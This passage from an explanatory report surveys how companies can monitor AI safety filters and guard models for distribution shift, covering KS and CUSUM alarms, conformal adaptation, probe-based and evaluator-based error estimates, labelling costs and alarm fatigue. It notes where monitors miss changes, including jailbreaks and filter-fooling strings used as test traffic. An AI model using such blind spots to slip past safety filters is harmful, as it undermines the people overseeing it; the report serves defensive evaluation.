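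To set the alarm line, the company runs the test on many stretches of unchanged traffic, notes the largest gap in each, and picks a value that few of those gaps exceed. Real windows hold more than five scores, because gaps in small samples are often due to chance.

The test is weakest in the tail of the distribution, where filters usually have their thresholds. If a false-positive rate doubles from 1% to 2% and nothing else changes, the gap is 0.01. In the earlier bell-curve example, where every score rises by 0.5 and the false-positive rate more than triples, the largest gap is still only about 0.20. In one of Leong's experiments, a reference of 100 scores gave an alarm line of 0.29, so a shift of that size would often not trigger the alarm. A reference of 500 scores lowered the line to 0.19, and the test then caught 10 of 10 gradual changes that affected 30% of traffic, up from 4 of 10.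 Shire and Kim's rate estimate avoids this weakness by directly measuring the share of scores above the threshold.

### What the test caught in 800 runs

Leong tried the KS test on two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two larger guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. In each run, a filter scored 500 harmless prompts and then 300 prompts of a new kind. The five new kinds were paraphrased harmful prompts, mixed-language prompts, long multi-part texts, jailbreaks from public collections, and prompts with strings designed to fool a filter. Leong tested each filter on each new kind with two window sizes and 20 random repeats per size, for a total of 800 runs.

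In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the alarm went off after the new prompts began and did not go off on a matching stream of unchanged traffic. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. No shift was missed entirely. The other 106 runs failed because the alarm went off before the change, on the unchanged stream, or both.

The delay depended on the filter as well as the shift. For mixed-language prompts, it averaged 32 prompts with DeBERTa and 94 with Llama Guard 3. A company therefore has to test a monitor with its own filter.

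These delays also depend on all the traffic changing at once. In a simulation where only part of it changed, the KS test caught at least 80% of the shifts only once the new prompts made up 20% of traffic. A test called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, reached that detection rate at 4%, after about 930 prompts. But its false alarms are unpredictable. On mixed harmless traffic, its false-alarm rate was about 100% in one run of the experiment and 6.6% in another, and Leong did not resolve the discrepancy. In the earlier launch example, refund requests in Spanish made up only 2% of the shop's harmless traffic, so the shop would need to monitor them separately.

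The study's main limitation is that most of the new prompts were harmful, while all the reference prompts were harmless. An alarm could mean only that the filter was correctly giving harmful prompts higher scores. The 86.8% therefore measures how well the test detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy, least of all one caused by a benign shift.

The study's software accidentally cut every prompt to its first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless material in 200 of the 300 long texts. The alarm still went off after an average of 25 to 47 prompts, depending on the filter. Unfamiliar but harmless text can probably set off the alarm, although the other 100 texts contained harmful passages.

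Mixed harmless traffic can cause false alarms. Leong combined general prompts, chat, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, then scored them with DeBERTa. The share of unchanged streams that caused an alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm threshold on representative mixed traffic reduced it to 2.6%. The experiment tested only one filter and excluded every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing. If those prompts were harmless, the experiment left out the false positives that a company would most want to find.

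### Adjusting the filter after an alarm

Once an alarm goes off, the company could make the filter more cautious while it investigates. One method is conformal prediction, in which the filter returns a set of plausible labels instead of just one. The company chooses a target, such as including the correct label 90% of the time, and uses labelled examples to decide how plausible a label must be to stay in the set. If the set contains both "harmless" and "harmful", or neither, the filter abstains and a person can decide.

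The 90% target is reliable only if new items resemble the labelled examples. After a shift, conformal adaptation is meant to restore that reliability by giving more weight to the old examples that look most like the new traffic. To find them, Leong trained a small classifier on the filter's internal representations to tell old prompts from new ones.

This classifier separated the old and new prompts perfectly for three of the four filters. None of the old examples looked new to it, so they all received the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no reweighting, and the software gave no warning that the step had failed.

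The likely cause is that each prompt's representation contained hundreds or thousands of numbers, while there were only a few hundred prompts. With so many numbers, a classifier can find differences that are due to chance. For Text-Moderation, the classifier distinguished two random samples of the same traffic with 94% accuracy on the prompts it had trained on, but did little better than chance on other prompts.

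Compressing the representations to 32 numbers raised the share of sets that included the correct label on public jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. But Leong did not measure how often the filters abstained, and a filter that always returned both labels would score 100%. The labelled examples were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the test provides little evidence of how the method would handle a benign shift.

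### Changes that the inputs cannot show

Reweighting can work for some kinds of change but not others. *Available Guardrails* tested this on software that sorts users' requests by intent, which faces a similar problem though it is not a safety filter. The software acts only on requests it classifies with high confidence, and at least 90% of those decisions are supposed to be correct.

In one test, requests outside the software's scope rose to 30% of traffic (a prior probability shift), and only 75.3% of the software's decisions were correct. Reweighting with the true proportions raised this to 93.5%, but the software acted on only 45.5% of requests. A company would normally have to estimate the proportions. With estimates, the software acted on 68.7% of requests, but only 86.7% of its decisions were correct, below the target.

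In another test, the requests stayed the same but some confident decisions that had been correct became wrong, which is called concept shift. For example, the name of a sweet might become slang for a drug. Comparing a safety filter's inputs or scores could not reveal that change, so detecting it would require new labels.

Small changes are hard to detect even with labels. The study's monitor labelled 5% of traffic. When 2.5% of the confident correct decisions became wrong, it detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time, which matches 17 of the study's 150 runs. This is because detecting a rise in errors from 5% to 7.5% takes about 540 labels by the NIST formula, and a monitor that labels 5% of traffic needs about 11,000 requests to collect them.

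### Estimating whether each decision is correct

A monitor can also estimate how likely each of the filter's decisions is to be wrong and sound an alarm when the estimates rise. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a general version, which uses estimated errors in place of true ones and calibrates the alarm to limit false alarms.

Sandoval and Topcu built a version for guard models. They trained two probes on a guard model's internal states, one for "safe" verdicts, where an error means missed harm, and one for "unsafe" verdicts, where an error means blocking something harmless. To test the monitor on Llama Guard 3, they took a category of harm that the probes had not been trained on and slowly raised its share of traffic from 0% to 30%. They ran this test ten times for each of ten categories.

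The new monitor detected all 100 changes, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 7,300 requests had arrived since the change began, about 420 of them from the new category. A KS test on the scores also detected all 100, slightly later, at 13.4%. But it raised no false alarms on 90 unchanged streams, while the new monitor raised 14. A company that only wants an alarm may well be better off with the simpler KS test.

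Another test added harmless items that Llama Guard 3 wrongly blocks to the traffic. The monitor caught the change in all 20 runs, typically when these items made up 5.7% of traffic. This test is closer to the false-positive spikes that worry product teams, but a count of flags would also have risen, because the filter blocked every added item.

The probes are more useful after an alarm. The company can label some recent items, retrain the probes and use them to correct the filter's verdicts. This restored the earlier performance in 79 of 100 cases, with a median of 600 labels per case. But nobody labels anything unless an alarm goes off. In two of five tests with several changes in a row, the last change caused no alarm, so there was no evidence of whether it had done damage. The method also needs access to the filter's internal states, which many vendors don't provide.

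In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) use a separate model to read the input and the guardrail's verdict, then judge whether the verdict is correct. This requires no internal access to the guardrail. They designed the method for products where privacy rules prevent staff from reading customers' messages. They tested it on 13 datasets, leaving each one out of the training examples when testing on it.

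The gains were largest for the weakest guardrail, Granite Guardian, whose verdicts were right 58% of the time. Given instructions and ten examples, GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether a Granite Guardian verdict was right in 84% of cases, about 26 points better than trusting every verdict. The best gains with the more accurate guardrails were 11 points for Qwen3Guard and 14 for gpt-oss-safeguard. Cheaper evaluators gained less. One that used embeddings gained 14 points with Granite Guardian but only 1 with gpt-oss-safeguard.

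The gains also disappeared on some datasets. For Granite Guardian, two of the three GPT-5.4 versions improved on 11 of the 13 datasets. One of the two exceptions was OpenOrca, the only dataset with no harmful items. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to catch false alarms, although the guardrail may have made few errors on it anyway.

Since a verdict can only be "safe" or "unsafe", a model that detects a wrong verdict also identifies the right one. The evaluator is in effect a second filter, and much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger model than the guardrails it checked.

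Some of the other evaluators also gave probabilities, but even the best-calibrated were off by about 21 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore advise against using the average probability as an estimate of the guardrail's accuracy. Ranking the verdicts by how likely they were to be correct was more useful. The best evaluators could accept the top 37.5% to 52% of verdicts with a 15% error rate. A company could use the same ranking to choose which verdicts people should review first.

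### Correcting the estimates with a few labels

As in Feng and colleagues' method, a few human labels can correct a model's biased estimates. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, apply this idea to continuous monitoring. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

estimated error rate = model's figure for unlabelled items + (true rate − model's figure) for labelled items

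Suppose a language model checks 10,000 of the filter's decisions and marks 4% as wrong. People then label a separate random sample of 500 decisions. The model marks 5% of that sample as wrong, and the people mark 3%. The corrected estimate is 4% + (3% − 5%), or 2%. This estimate is right on average even if the model is poor, but a poor model makes it less precise.

In a test on an image classifier, the true error rate passed the allowed limit at step 600. The method that combined human labels with labels from a model raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only human labels raised one at about step 800. A method with no human labels never raised an alarm during the test. The human labels therefore mattered more than the model's. The study did not test safety filters.

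### Do alarms cost more attention than they save?

Axelsson expected security staff to ignore alarms after too many false ones, a tendency called alarm fatigue. None of the monitoring studies above measured how staff respond to false alarms, but their false-alarm rates show how large the burden could be.

Suppose the shop monitors 12 combinations of surface, language and input type, and treats each day's traffic for each combination as one stream. At the 23.4% false-alarm rate that Leong measured on mixed traffic, it would get about 84 false alarms a month. If there is one real shift a month, staff would have to investigate about 85 alarms to find it. At 600 labels per alarm, they would label about 50,000 items. On these numbers, the shop would do better to ignore the alarms and use 10,800 labels to test 900 random harmless items from every combination, which is enough to detect a doubling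 of the false-positive rate from 1%.

However, most of this work comes from a badly set alarm threshold. At the recalibrated rate of 2.6%, the shop would get about nine false alarms a month. Staff can also look for an obvious cause before labelling anything, which may take minutes. An alarm can come within hours of a sudden change, while a monthly sample may take weeks to show it. The alarms are therefore probably worth having if the company sets the threshold using its own mixed traffic and keeps the first check quick. If it can't do both, it should spend the time on random samples.

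### A workable combination

The shop should run separate, lightweight alarms for each surface and language. It could track the distribution of scores, the flag rate and the share of requests that get no valid score, since a tight token limit can stop a filter from returning valid scores. Leong recommends updating the reference sample over time so that slow, harmless changes don't keep setting off alarms. But updating the sample also hides slow changes that matter, so the shop should also keep the sample from its last full validation and compare current data with it every month.

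People should label a small random sample from each surface every week, even when no alarm has gone off. The sample has to include messages that the filter passed. With 100 items a week, the shop would take about nine weeks to detect a doubling of a 1% false-positive rate, but the sample is still needed because it can reveal a change in what the same words mean. It will contain very few harmful messages, so the shop also has to keep testing the filter on the harmful items it constructed.

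Finally, every alarm should come with a list of recent changes on that surface, including new features, prompt edits, model and filter versions, policy changes and marketing campaigns. If one of them could explain the alarm, staff can run the test for that type of change. If none does, they can label 50 messages from the days before the alarm and 50 from after it, and compare the filter's errors on the two sets.

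Suppose an alarm goes off for Spanish messages on a Tuesday. The list shows no software changes, but a student discount started on Monday. Many of the new messages mention exams, and some say "me muero" ("I'm dying"), which the filter scores as a sign of self-harm. Staff label 50 new messages and 50 older ones, and find that the filter wrongly flagged six of the new messages and none of the older ones. The shop can add those six to its regression test and have a Spanish-speaking reviewer check flagged messages from students while it fixes the filter.
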